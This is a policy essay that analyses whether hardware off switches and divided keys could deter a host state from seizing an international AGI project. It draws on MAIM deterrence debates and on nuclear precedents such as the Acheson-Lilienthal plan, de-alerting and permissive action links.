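In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the footnote on the switches begins, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." It then describes a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. In another footnote, the author admits to being more hesitant about the whole project now, partly because automated AI research seems more likely than before to speed up progress only modestly.

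### Who gains by moving first

Before anyone installs the switches, the host state could easily seize the American data centres, but it would not gain much. There would be no AGI to take, and the other founders could still cut off supplies. Forethought lists withholding chips, or the lithography machines that chip factories need, among the threats they could make. At this stage the other founders, not the host, gain by moving first. They keep their leverage if they refuse to send chips to American sites until the switches work. Otherwise, a large stock of unswitched chips could build up there, and the threat to withhold more would lose its force.

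The project's timetable works against such patience. The author wants training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, ideally starting fairly soon, but chips with secure built-in switches are years away. The project might therefore reach a breakthrough with its switches half installed. The host would then already have something worth seizing, and would know that the remaining switches were coming.

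If a breakthrough came just after the switches were in place, the model would be running on decrypted weights, so engineers who took over a working data centre might copy them despite the divided key. Then only the off switches could stop them.

The host might also have reason to fear the other eight founders. They hold eight shares of the key, two more than they need, so they could decrypt the model without American consent, run it on their own half of the chips and switch off the American half. This would break the project's rules, but the key works with shares from enough founders, regardless of votes. The eight are unlikely to try it, because they depend on American protection. Still, the two sides are in the position of Schelling's householder and burglar, because each could switch off the other's half, and whichever did so first would have the only half still running.

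Now consider a foreign leader who learns that American soldiers have entered a data centre and sent the staff home. They may be seizing it, or they may be responding to a break-in by spies. The leader's engineers think the soldiers could disable the off switch within two days. Let *C* be the cost of stopping the project by mistake and *L* the cost of letting a real seizure succeed. The leader should use the switch if the chance of a seizure is above

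*C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a successful seizure would be nine times as bad as a mistaken stop, the threshold for using the switch is 10%. A leader who was sure the switch would still work next week would wait for better information, but the risk of losing it makes a 10% suspicion enough to act on.

If a switch only pauses the chips for a week, a mistake does little harm, so a leader will use it on slight evidence. The pause also gives the host a week to find a way round the switch. A leader will hesitate to use a switch that destroys the chips, perhaps until it no longer works, because a mistake would do far more damage. Finnveden's variant largely removes the pressure to act early, as long as each country keeps its chips at home. Soldiers in Texas cannot quickly stop Japan from destroying chips in Japan, so Japan can wait. But destroying them would leave the American half running.

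The third occasion for a seizure is a dispute among the members, perhaps over trade. The eight other founders own on average less than 2% of the project each. A founder that stopped the project would lose little of the profit, while the United States would lose most of it, so the threat to stop it is believable. The draft treaty also creates an occasion for a dispute, because it is interim and the members must replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. As the deadline approached, the United States would have to choose between negotiating while other countries can still switch the project off and removing their switches first. A keyholder that noticed technicians working on the switches would have to decide that day whether to use its own.

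Forethought leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone. Suppose each of the eight foreign leaders had a 2% chance a year of using it by mistake or for gain. If one leader were enough, the chance of a wrongful stop would be about 15% a year. If three had to agree, and they decided independently, the chance would be well below 0.1%. But a dispute would anger several of them at once, so their decisions would not be independent. Three governments may also need longer to agree than the two days they would have in the seizure described above.

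### Rivals outside the project

A seizure would alarm even countries that hold no key, especially China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, without trying to stop it. The builder could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. The paper argues that other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a state that expected this would not attempt it. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

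The sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting a training run so that the model performs poorly. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that large data centres cannot escape this, because building one underground takes three to five times as long and saboteurs can reach it during construction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishing an attack after it happens, MAIM depends on a believable threat to stop a project before it succeeds.

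Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off switches among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. A keyholder could shut down a data centre without a missile strike. But in Forethought's project, the United States and its allies would hold all the keys. China would have to trust a US ally such as Canada or Germany to act in time, and would probably keep its own means of sabotage ready.

Suppose the United States seizes the project, the foreign keyholders use their switches, and American engineers need three months to get the chips running again. Without the switches, the United States might have had AGI at full capacity on the day of the seizure, before anyone could respond. The delay gives Beijing three months to protest, support the keyholders or speed up its own programme. It also sets a deadline for any Chinese attack, because an attack would achieve much less once the chips are running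 again.

A simple calculation shows how the deadline works. Say that Beijing values a peaceful end to the crisis at 100, a strike that stops the project at 40, because of the damage and the risk of war, and American success at 0. Let *q* be the chance that the crisis ends peacefully in the coming week and *r* the chance that the engineers break the lock in that week. Waiting another week is better if

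60*q* > 40*r*.

With a 5% chance of a peaceful end each week, Beijing waits if it puts the weekly chance of a broken lock below 7.5%. If it knew that the lock would hold for three months, *r* would be zero until the last week and it would have no reason to strike early. If it could only guess how long the lock would hold, it might strike at once. A lock of known strength therefore gives rivals less reason to strike early than one of uncertain strength, though it concentrates the danger at the end. The host could still give Beijing a reason to strike early by moving air defences to the site, because waiting would then make a strike harder each week.

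### Would rivals know when to strike?

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns what rivals can see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing than its American competitors. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, that work may be spread over many laboratories, and that spying can itself raise tensions. A state may mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Fear of missing a real bid and losing everything pushes it towards attacking on weak evidence, and a rival that knows this may attack first.

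Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a missile launch. A leading state could take many small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify a war. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage is believable, because destroyed data centres can be rebuilt and the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a believable threat would deter. A state would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going.

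Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They do propose a red line, AI research that runs without human researchers, and cite projections that such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be exact, noting that no country has tested how large a cyberattack on the power grid would bring an American nuclear response. They add that a state that keeps going would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

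The reply is convincing on vague red lines but weaker on speed, because rivals would need the months that the projections forecast. A seizure, however, would be much easier to recognise than gradual progress in research, since there would be soldiers in a shared data centre and foreign leaders announcing that their switches had failed. The switches would therefore provide much of the warning that Arnold finds missing. A clear warning should make the host more reluctant to begin a seizure. But once a seizure has begun, the warning also makes an attack easier to justify, and an ordinary fault in the switches could be mistaken for the start of a seizure.

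### The doubts about preventive war

Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would attack and set American development back by at least six months, for a combined probability of 42%. He then gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which brings the probability of the whole sequence to about 25%. Delaney thinks cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes, and missile strikes more likely than nuclear strikes, so most of the 42% is for attacks well short of open war.

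Others put the risk of war lower. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that the risk depends on. Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of the range of estimates. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

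*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, and that this complacency lowers the risk of preventive war. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop a rival's programme, and missile strikes on a nuclear power could lead to catastrophe. But the paper allows for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

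A seizure would weaken some of these doubts, but not all of them. Governments that had built a shared project with off switches would already be taking AGI seriously, and their rivals would have seen this. A state that had just betrayed its closest allies would also not look harmless. But rivals would fear nuclear retaliation as much as before, which is the best reason to expect them to use the delay for cyberattacks, theft of the model or diplomacy before they considered missiles.

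### Rushing out an unsafe system

A rival that sees the deadline coming could also deploy its own AI before it is safe. David Tan models this choice in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two countries race to deploy AGI. In his model, the payoff to the country that deploys first is

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the payoff to the other is

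*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

*V* is the value of AGI, π the chance that it turns out safe, *D* the harm a catastrophe does to each country, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the second-place country's share of the prize. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / (π(1 − 2*S*)), however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment has a cost of 10 and an even chance of being safe, each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. Each country would then rather deploy first than second if AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 120. At a value of 50, a country can expect to lose 35 by deploying first and 50 by coming second, so it deploys. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 20 to 120, the suicide region.

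A leader with no close rival can wait for the higher threshold, but once a rival is about to deploy, the lower one applies. This is why inspection can ease the race early on but set off a rush near its end, which Tan calls breakout instability. An off switch in a seized data centre could have a similar effect. If everyone knows the American chips will be idle for three months, China knows how long it has to deploy first.

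Sharing the prize raises the threshold for going first. In the example, if the loser received about 45% of the prize, both countries would wait until deployment was good for the two of them together. Forethought's project would offer much less. It reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, with half of that divided equally and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive roughly 1%. If it also bought every share on sale, it would have about 24%, which would raise the threshold in the example from 20 to about 38. Profits are also a poor substitute for security, so a government that feared subjugation might not accept a share of any size as compensation.

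The result depends on the strong assumption that a country that holds back expects its rival to deploy just as unsafely. If one country's restraint made the other more cautious, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan contrasts his model with an earlier one from RAND, in which countries choose whether to race at all and can cooperate stably if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. A shared project would do the most good while countries are still making that choice, before anyone is close to deployment.

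### Persuading rivals that they are safe

Rivals would have less reason to strike or to rush if they believed that the United States would leave them alone even if it had a monopoly on powerful AI. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could demonstrate this, and they find ordinary promises weak. The gain from breaking a promise could exceed any penalty other countries could still impose. The people in power may also change, or may want different things once they have much more power.

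In their model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominating its rivals. A deposit that the government loses only if it breaks its word can help, but money spent in advance to show good intentions does not, because it is gone whatever the government does later. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment.

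Forethought's project would put half of its chips in this position. Patell and Guest worry that a deposit which seems large today could look trivial to a country with powerful AI. The project would ease that worry, because the chips abroad would multiply along with the chips at home. It would not remove another worry, that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. The country holding them would therefore have to destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, which would put it under the same pressure as the leader who is about to lose an off switch.

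Patell and Guest consider a mechanism that would automatically lock or destroy important American assets if it detected an American first strike, so that frightened people would not be making the decision. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violation would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic mechanism could respond to a false alarm, and rivals could try to cause one. If someone had the power to override it, an aggressive government would try to take control of the override.

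Restraint can be worthwhile without reassuring rivals completely. Rivals will be unsure whether AI can bring lasting dominance and whether the United States would use it against them, and Patell and Guest think modest measures may keep such rivals from going to war. They concede that the measures would probably fail against a rival convinced of both. A seizure would push rivals towards that conviction. Speeches and the appointment of moderate officials would immediately lose most of their value, while chips in foreign hands would still be out of reach.

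Rivals can also make themselves harder to dominate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends resilience alongside mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) builds a strategy around resilience, inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In Powell's condition, resilience reduces the expected shift in power. Better defences that cut this shift from 40 percentage points to 20 would bring it below the 25 points needed to justify war in the earlier example.

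## Races to rearm under nuclear disarmament and de-alerting

Forethought would divide a shared project's data centres between the United States and its partners, so that no country could seize them all. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed the same arrangement for atomic plants. The five consultants who wrote it for the US State Department wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines, its stocks of bomb material and the plants that produced it.

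The consultants began by studying inspection but gave up on it as the main safeguard. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and they thought suspicion of a neighbour's secret work would push each country into secret work of its own. A monopoly would make enforcement simpler because any national uranium mine would break the rules, so an observer who found one would not have to prove what its owner intended.

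### A year's warning

The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they were in, and the consultants admitted that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They relied instead on spreading the plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants also wanted the Authority to keep stockpiles small and, where feasible, to denature them, which means mixing the explosive material with another form of the same element that makes it unsuitable for bombs.

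They estimated that, with these precautions, a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The plan left some safer power reactors under national control, and a country that diverted material from one of those might need two or three years to make even a small number of bombs.

The consultants were much vaguer about how other countries should use the year. They wanted a warning early enough for nations to act "alone or in concert", and they mentioned defensive measures without listing any. Christopher Ford, a former American official, describes the most obvious response in New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*: other governments would probably seize the plants on their own soil and build arsenals to match. The prospect of such a race might deter a host from seizing its plants in the first place, because its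 lead would be too short to be worth having.

The one-year estimate was open to doubt from the start. Twelve Manhattan Project members, including Oppenheimer, explained in a State Department press release (1946) that removing the denaturant required a separation plant. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had a working plant would need only months, so the scientists advised against counting on denaturing for a full year unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. But the Authority would have run separation plants in several countries, and a host country might have seized both the denatured material and a plant to purify it on the same day.

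The race would also have been unequal at first. Only the United States had bombs, factories for making them and people who had made them before. The plan let it keep making bombs until a later stage, which the consultants left the government to choose. They wanted the United States to be relatively secure if the plan collapsed, so for the first several years another country that seized the plants on its territory would have faced an existing American arsenal, while the United States could have seized the plants in Tennessee without facing anything comparable. No government put the plan into effect.

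### Schelling's case against a world without nuclear weapons

By 2009, abolishing nuclear weapons had become a respectable policy goal again. Henry Kissinger and three other elder statesmen had called for it in the *Wall Street Journal*, and President Obama had endorsed it in a speech in Prague. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complained that almost no supporters of abolition had asked why a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some.

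His argument starts with what it means to have the bomb. He had once written that Switzerland did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A disarmed nuclear power would likewise have a schedule for how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which has already built some, might need a few weeks or less. A treaty can eliminate weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them, so it can at most lengthen the schedule.

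Schelling doubted that inspectors could guarantee a long delay before a country rearmed. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and the water at the bottom of a well would hide its radiation. He believed that even if no government was planning aggression, a responsible government would keep some plutonium available for a crisis and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

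If a major war breaks out or looks likely after nuclear disarmament, each government expects the others to rebuild their weapons, so it hurries to rebuild its own. The winner of this race will have a few bombs when its rival is about to have some. It can bomb the rival's laboratories and stores while it keeps building, threaten to do so unless the rival stops work and lets in teams to search for whatever is left, or strike the rival's leadership and demand surrender. Schelling remarked that all of these would be in the interest of self-defence.

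Governments would foresee this in peacetime. None would want to rearm second, so each would keep teams ready to rebuild, hold practice drills and select targets among the others' nuclear facilities. "The urge to preempt would dominate", he concluded, and every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. The reciprocal fear of surprise attack would begin with the first steps towards building a bomb.

Schelling's proposed solution was a crash "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would rebuild small deterrent forces together, subject to the same inspections that had verified their disarmament. No country would then have a nuclear monopoly to exploit. But governments would have to agree on it just before a war or in its opening weeks, and each day of talks would favour a country that had already started rearming in secret.

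### Would governments race?

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a guest post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Bollfrass (2009) accepts that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but denies that a crisis would make it carry out the plan. A government would first weigh the costs and benefits, and he thinks Schelling exaggerates the benefits, because nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities and destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy gave up only when it faced the defeat of its armies. The costs would be high, because powers that had agreed to disarm would have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. He adds that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material, and that they would never have disarmed without first improving their relations.

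The point about cities does not answer Schelling's scenario, in which the first bombs fall on laboratories and stores. A handful of bombs might be enough to destroy these if the attacker knew where they were. Good relations when a treaty is signed also may not last through the decades it is in force. The argument from enforcement is stronger, because a government that expects an attack on its workshops within days can't count on finishing a bomb. But enforcement works only if rebuilding takes longer than other governments need to notice it and act.

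Gavin, reviewing the Cold War ideas behind Schelling's picture of nervous governments, argues that Schelling and others often held a simplistic view of past surprise attacks and arms races. If governments have usually been slower to panic than Schelling assumed, a disarmed world would be calmer than he feared, though a single government that panicked quickly could still start a race to rearm.

The writer Jonathan Schell accepted that disarmed countries could rebuild, and saw this as a reason to disarm. As a review of his book *The Abolition* in the Peace Calendar explains, if countries took the warheads off their missiles, the world would be as far from annihilation as the time needed to put them back. If they dismantled the warheads too, that delay would grow to the time needed to build new ones. Deterrence would survive, because a government that rebuilt its arsenal could expect its rivals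 to do the same. Schell calls the surviving knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons as much a source of reassurance as of danger in a later book, quoted in *Sunday Sermon* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2007).

A critic of *The Abolition* in the New York Review of Books objected that people would still live under nuclear deterrence, which largely negated the noble sentiments of Schell's earlier work. That is fair, but a deterrent that takes weeks to assemble can't destroy a city within hours of a false radar alarm. The harder problem for Schell is that a country's ability to rebuild its weapons deters an attack only if that ability would survive the attack. Unlike a submarine at sea, which can retaliate after its home port is destroyed, a bomb factory is useless for retaliation once it is in ruins.

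Some supporters of weaponless deterrence would therefore spread the capacity to rebuild over many protected sites. Suppose the winner of a race has five bombs, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. It has about a one-in-three chance of destroying every site if its rival has five, but if the rival has 20, at least 15 would survive. Even if the winner waited until it had 20 bombs, its chance of destroying all 20 sites would be about 1%, and the rival would probably have finished weapons of its own by then.

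Twenty sites also give more people access to bomb material and give a faction more places to seize. If the sites are always ready to start work, the warning time shrinks. If inspectors visit them, a future attacker may learn where they are, an objection Schelling raised against storing warheads under inspection. In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell asks whether abolition is possible only among nations living in harmony or also among rivals and even enemies. Enemies would need sites that could survive an attack even if everyone knew where they were, or sites that no inspector had seen.

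### Adding hours to a launch

De-alerting applies the same idea to weapons that countries keep. Technicians alter the missiles so that nobody can fire them until the change is undone, which may take hours, days or weeks. The aim is to prevent an unintended war. Military personnel in American launch control centres on high alert have only three or four minutes to decide whether a warning of an attack is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

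*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) opens with a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw an unidentified rocket rising off Norway. The case used to order a nuclear response was activated in an emergency for the first time, and President Yeltsin conferred with his advisers. Officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. The rocket was an American probe for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

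When Blair and colleagues wrote, the United States and Russia could together fire more than 5,000 warheads within half an hour. Wright (2017), in *We’ve Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*, reported that both countries still kept about 900 weapons ready to launch within minutes. The changes that Blair and colleagues described vary greatly in how long they take to reverse:

| Weapons | Change | What it takes to reverse |
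|---|---|---|
| American Minuteman III missiles | Pin open the switches that let the engines ignite | Crews have to enter each of about 500 silos |
| Russian missiles in silos | Remove the device that raises the heavy lid | A large crane at each silo |
| Russian missiles on trucks | Disable the launchers | At least a few hours |
| Submarines on both sides | Leave launch preparations undone | At least 24 hours |
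| Missiles awaiting retirement | Take off the warheads and store them | Weeks |

Some de-alerting was already routine. About half of the American missile submarines at sea needed some 18 hours to prepare for launch, partly because crews had to remove plates from the launch tubes. By contrast, a 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other added almost no delay, because crews could reload the targets within seconds.

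With enough missiles off alert, leaders could not fire on a warning and would have to wait to see whether it was real. The delay would also hinder anyone who seized control of the weapons. For three days during the attempted coup of August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the chief of the general staff held the power to launch nuclear weapons. Had the missiles been off alert, their order would have had to go to maintenance crews before launch crews, giving others time to refuse or intervene.

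### The race to restore readiness

Obama had promised as a candidate to work with Russia to take ballistic missiles off hair-trigger alert. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, his administration decided to keep the existing posture "for the present". It had considered putting fewer land-based missiles on alert and fewer submarines at sea, but warned that this might make a crisis less stable by giving an adversary an "incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete."

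The race might begin when one government sends crews to its silos as a precaution because a crisis is getting worse. The other sees the vehicles arrive and sends its own crews. If one side gets ahead, it will have some hours when it can fire most of its missiles and the other can't. It may be tempted to strike first during those hours, and the side behind may fire whatever missiles it has ready before it loses them.

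In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, Ford traces the disagreement over de-alerting to different fears. Supporters mainly fear a launch by mistake, while opponents mainly fear deliberate aggression. Schelling thought some measures to reduce alert made sense but considered the more drastic proposals hasty. If the military stored warheads away from their missiles, an enemy could disable a weapon by hitting the missile, the warhead or the road between them. Planners had spaced out the Minuteman silos so that no enemy weapon could destroy more than one missile, and putting the warheads in a few central stores would undo that protection.

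A race would also cancel the safety gain when it mattered most, because once crews had restored the missiles to high alert, a false alarm could again lead to a launch, and people would be readier to believe one during a crisis. Suppose that high alert carries a 0.1% chance of a mistaken launch each year, and that a crisis bad enough to start a race comes once in 20 years. Over those 20 years, the risk of a mistaken launch adds up to about 2%. Even if de-alerting removed all of that risk, it would make nuclear war more likely if the race added more than two percentage points to the chance of an attack in such a crisis. Nobody knows the true values, which is one reason the two camps have not persuaded each other.

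Blair and colleagues rely on a reserve that an attacker cannot find. Their plan would keep six American submarines at sea with up to 576 warheads, besides about 500 Minuteman missiles immobilised by pins, with three warheads each. If Russia attacked before the Americans had removed the pins and destroyed 90% of the Minutemen, about 150 of their warheads would survive, leaving the United States with about 726 including those on the submarines. If Russia waited until the missiles were ready and the Americans fired on warning, it would face about 2,076. Attacking early would cut the retaliation by about two thirds, but each of the remaining 726 warheads could destroy the centre of a large city. Russia would also need at least 500 warheads ready to fire to hit 500 silos, so it would probably have to return many of its missiles to readiness first.

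The submarines in this plan are not on high alert either and would need a day to prepare. The delay does not matter as long as they survive it and somebody is left to give the order. The second condition is less likely to hold, because Blair and colleagues themselves describe both countries' command posts and political leaders as vulnerable.

Russia's reserve would be thinner, with two submarines at sea and between nine and 18 truck-mounted missiles hidden in the field. If an attacker had an independent 30% chance of finding each submarine, it would have a 9% chance of finding both Russian ones and less than a 0.1% chance of finding all six American ones. The Russian government would therefore have more reason to restore its forces to alert at the first sign of trouble. Kristensen and McKinzie (2013), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude that de-alerting can be done securely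 and stably, and attribute the fear of instability to Cold War thinking. These figures support their conclusion better for the American force of 1997 than for the Russian one.

### Head starts, reserves and the first visible step

Rebuilding bombs and restoring missiles follow the same timetable on different scales. Let *A* be the time the first state to move needs to finish, *B* the time its rival needs, and *d* the delay before the rival notices and starts. The first state then has a monopoly for

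*d* + *B* − *A*,

and other countries have *A* − *d* in which to stop it before it finishes. Some illustrative cases, in weeks:

| | *A* | *B* | *d* | Time to stop the first state | Length of its monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 50 | 50 | 4 | 46 | 4 |
| Both fast | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first state fast | 6 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both fast, early notice | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

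If every country needs the same time to rebuild, the first to start has a monopoly only for as long as the others take to notice, whether rebuilding takes six weeks or 50. Long rebuilding times also give other countries a chance to enforce the treaty. The 1946 plan aimed for both equal and long times, with similar plants in several countries and a year's work between a seizure and a useful arsenal. Schelling's scenario is closest to the second row, or to the third if one government has hidden more plutonium than the rest. De-alerting plans need matching times as well. Under the 1997 proposals, Russian truck launchers might be ready within hours, but submarines on both sides would take at least a day.

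Equal ability to rearm is not enough for stability if a short nuclear monopoly would be decisive. A four-week monopoly with a few bombs could decide a war if the rival's whole programme were in two known buildings, but it would achieve little against a programme spread across 20 protected ones. A protected reserve also makes small inequalities tolerable. A government with missiles safe at sea can let a rival finish rearming a day or even a week earlier, so it has less reason to start rearming when it is unsure what the rival is doing.

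The visibility of the first step determines *d*, but it can also cause alarm. Schelling recalled that Cold War planners wanted any steps to raise readiness in a crisis to be unnoticeable, to avoid frightening the enemy, but also so conspicuous that the enemy could see when nobody was taking them. They settled on keeping such steps to a minimum. Seeing the first step gives a government with a secure reserve time to ask questions, but may lead a government without one to race or attack.

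Some weapons are also easier to monitor than others. Blair and colleagues suggest electronic seals that would report by satellite if anyone put back a part removed from a missile, but neither country can check the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements. In his 1960 essay, Schelling proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other build observation posts on their soil, but he cautioned that a warning network meant to reassure both sides might raise too many false alarms.

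Even a clearly visible step may be ambiguous. A frightened government sends its submarines to sea and its missile trucks into the forest to protect them, but an aggressor might do the same before an attack. An agreement could allow forces to leave their bases while still disabled, so that a government could protect them without preparing to fire. American submarine crews could keep their missiles disabled at sea by removing the guidance systems and storing them on board, but Russian crews could not, because they cannot reach their missiles from inside the vessel.

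Nobody has tested either scheme in full. The nuclear powers have never disarmed and then gone through a major crisis, and the United States and Russia have never had nearly all their missiles off alert at once. They came closest to the latter in the autumn of 1991, after the failed coup in Moscow. Over a few days, President Bush took the strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. A week later President Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Neither waited for a treaty, but relations were improving, and each side still had thousands of warheads it could launch within minutes.

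## Locked nuclear weapons on foreign soil and the French bomb in Algeria

The United States put coded locks on nuclear weapons that it kept in other countries, whereas nobody has tested nuclear disarmament or full de-alerting. By the late 1960s it had about 7,000 weapons in NATO Europe, according to declassified documents on Turkey published by the National Security Archive (2019). The host countries' nearby troops far outnumbered the American detachments guarding the weapons. These countries' position resembled that of a state with locked AI chips on its soil.

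### Thin custody

American law prohibited foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. In December 1957 the United States nevertheless offered to store warheads in Europe under American "custody" and release them to NATO commanders if war came. The law did not use the word "custody", which NATO's military headquarters took to mean that an unauthorized person could get at a weapon only by "an act of force". The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), notes that nobody specified how much force. According to a State Department paper, the agreements with host countries also did not explain how the United States would exercise its control.

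For weapons that did not have to be ready at once, an American custodian held back a part the warhead needed to explode, such as the arming plug. Doing this with Jupiter and Thor missiles would have slowed the launch too much, so control depended on the agreement with the host country and on an American taking part in the launch. In 1960 NATO also began keeping allied aircraft on alert with complete American bombs aboard. That year, as Sokolski and Tertrais (2013) recount in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, a congressional committee found that the protection against theft or unauthorised use consisted of one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

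Staff of that committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, feared that coup leaders might seize some of these poorly guarded weapons, as documents from the National Security Archive show. They were thinking of Turkey, where officers had overthrown the government in 1960. The staff had heard that General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, twice came close to ordering all the weapons out during that coup. Norstad denied it and said that his headquarters had only done a routine review of its evacuation plans. The committee's report urged the government to improve those plans and put a lock on every weapon in NATO Europe.

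### What the locks did

The lock, called a permissive action link, was an electromechanical device that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code held by the Americans. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all weapons sent to NATO commands, including those meant for American forces. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported him but worried that the government might fit every type of weapon before anyone had experience using the locks. The first request to Congress was for $23.3 million.

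A host could still take a locked weapon, as John Pender, a State Department lawyer, pointed out in July 1961 when he reviewed an early proposal for such locks. But he added that a lock "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure", according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints the archive's notes on the documents. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for change. But Kennedy asked for urgent measures during the Berlin crisis that summer, and the task force he consulted recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces.

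How long a lock would hold depended on its design and on the thief. In the early 1980s, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit locks, which allow 10,000 codes. A thief who could try one code every 30 seconds without penalty could try them all in three and a half days. If the lock disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses, he would have to take the warhead apart. Mutinous soldiers would probably fail at this, but a government with a weapons laboratory and several months might at least recover the nuclear material for a bomb of its own.

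The United States could use the delay to send troops, press the host government or destroy the weapon. Kennedy's advisers studied how to destroy weapons before they could be captured, and how to protect secret information about them if a faction inside a host country attacked. Without a lock, the guards would have had to do all this before the thieves reached the weapon.

### Why no host seized early

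The locks arrived slowly, so for years some hosts had unlocked weapons on their soil while locks were on the way. The worked example predicts an early seizure in this situation, but no host is known to have seized a weapon. At a White House briefing in May 1962, officials told members of Congress that the president had resumed sending weapons to allied forces. He did not order the locks until five weeks later. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* followed in March 1963, and in 1976 President Ford was still issuing instructions that all weapons in NATO Europe must have locks.

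The locks had no expiring licence or renewal date, so once installed, they gave a host no reason to act by a particular day. This helps explain the calm after installation, but not the calm while the hosts were waiting for the locks.

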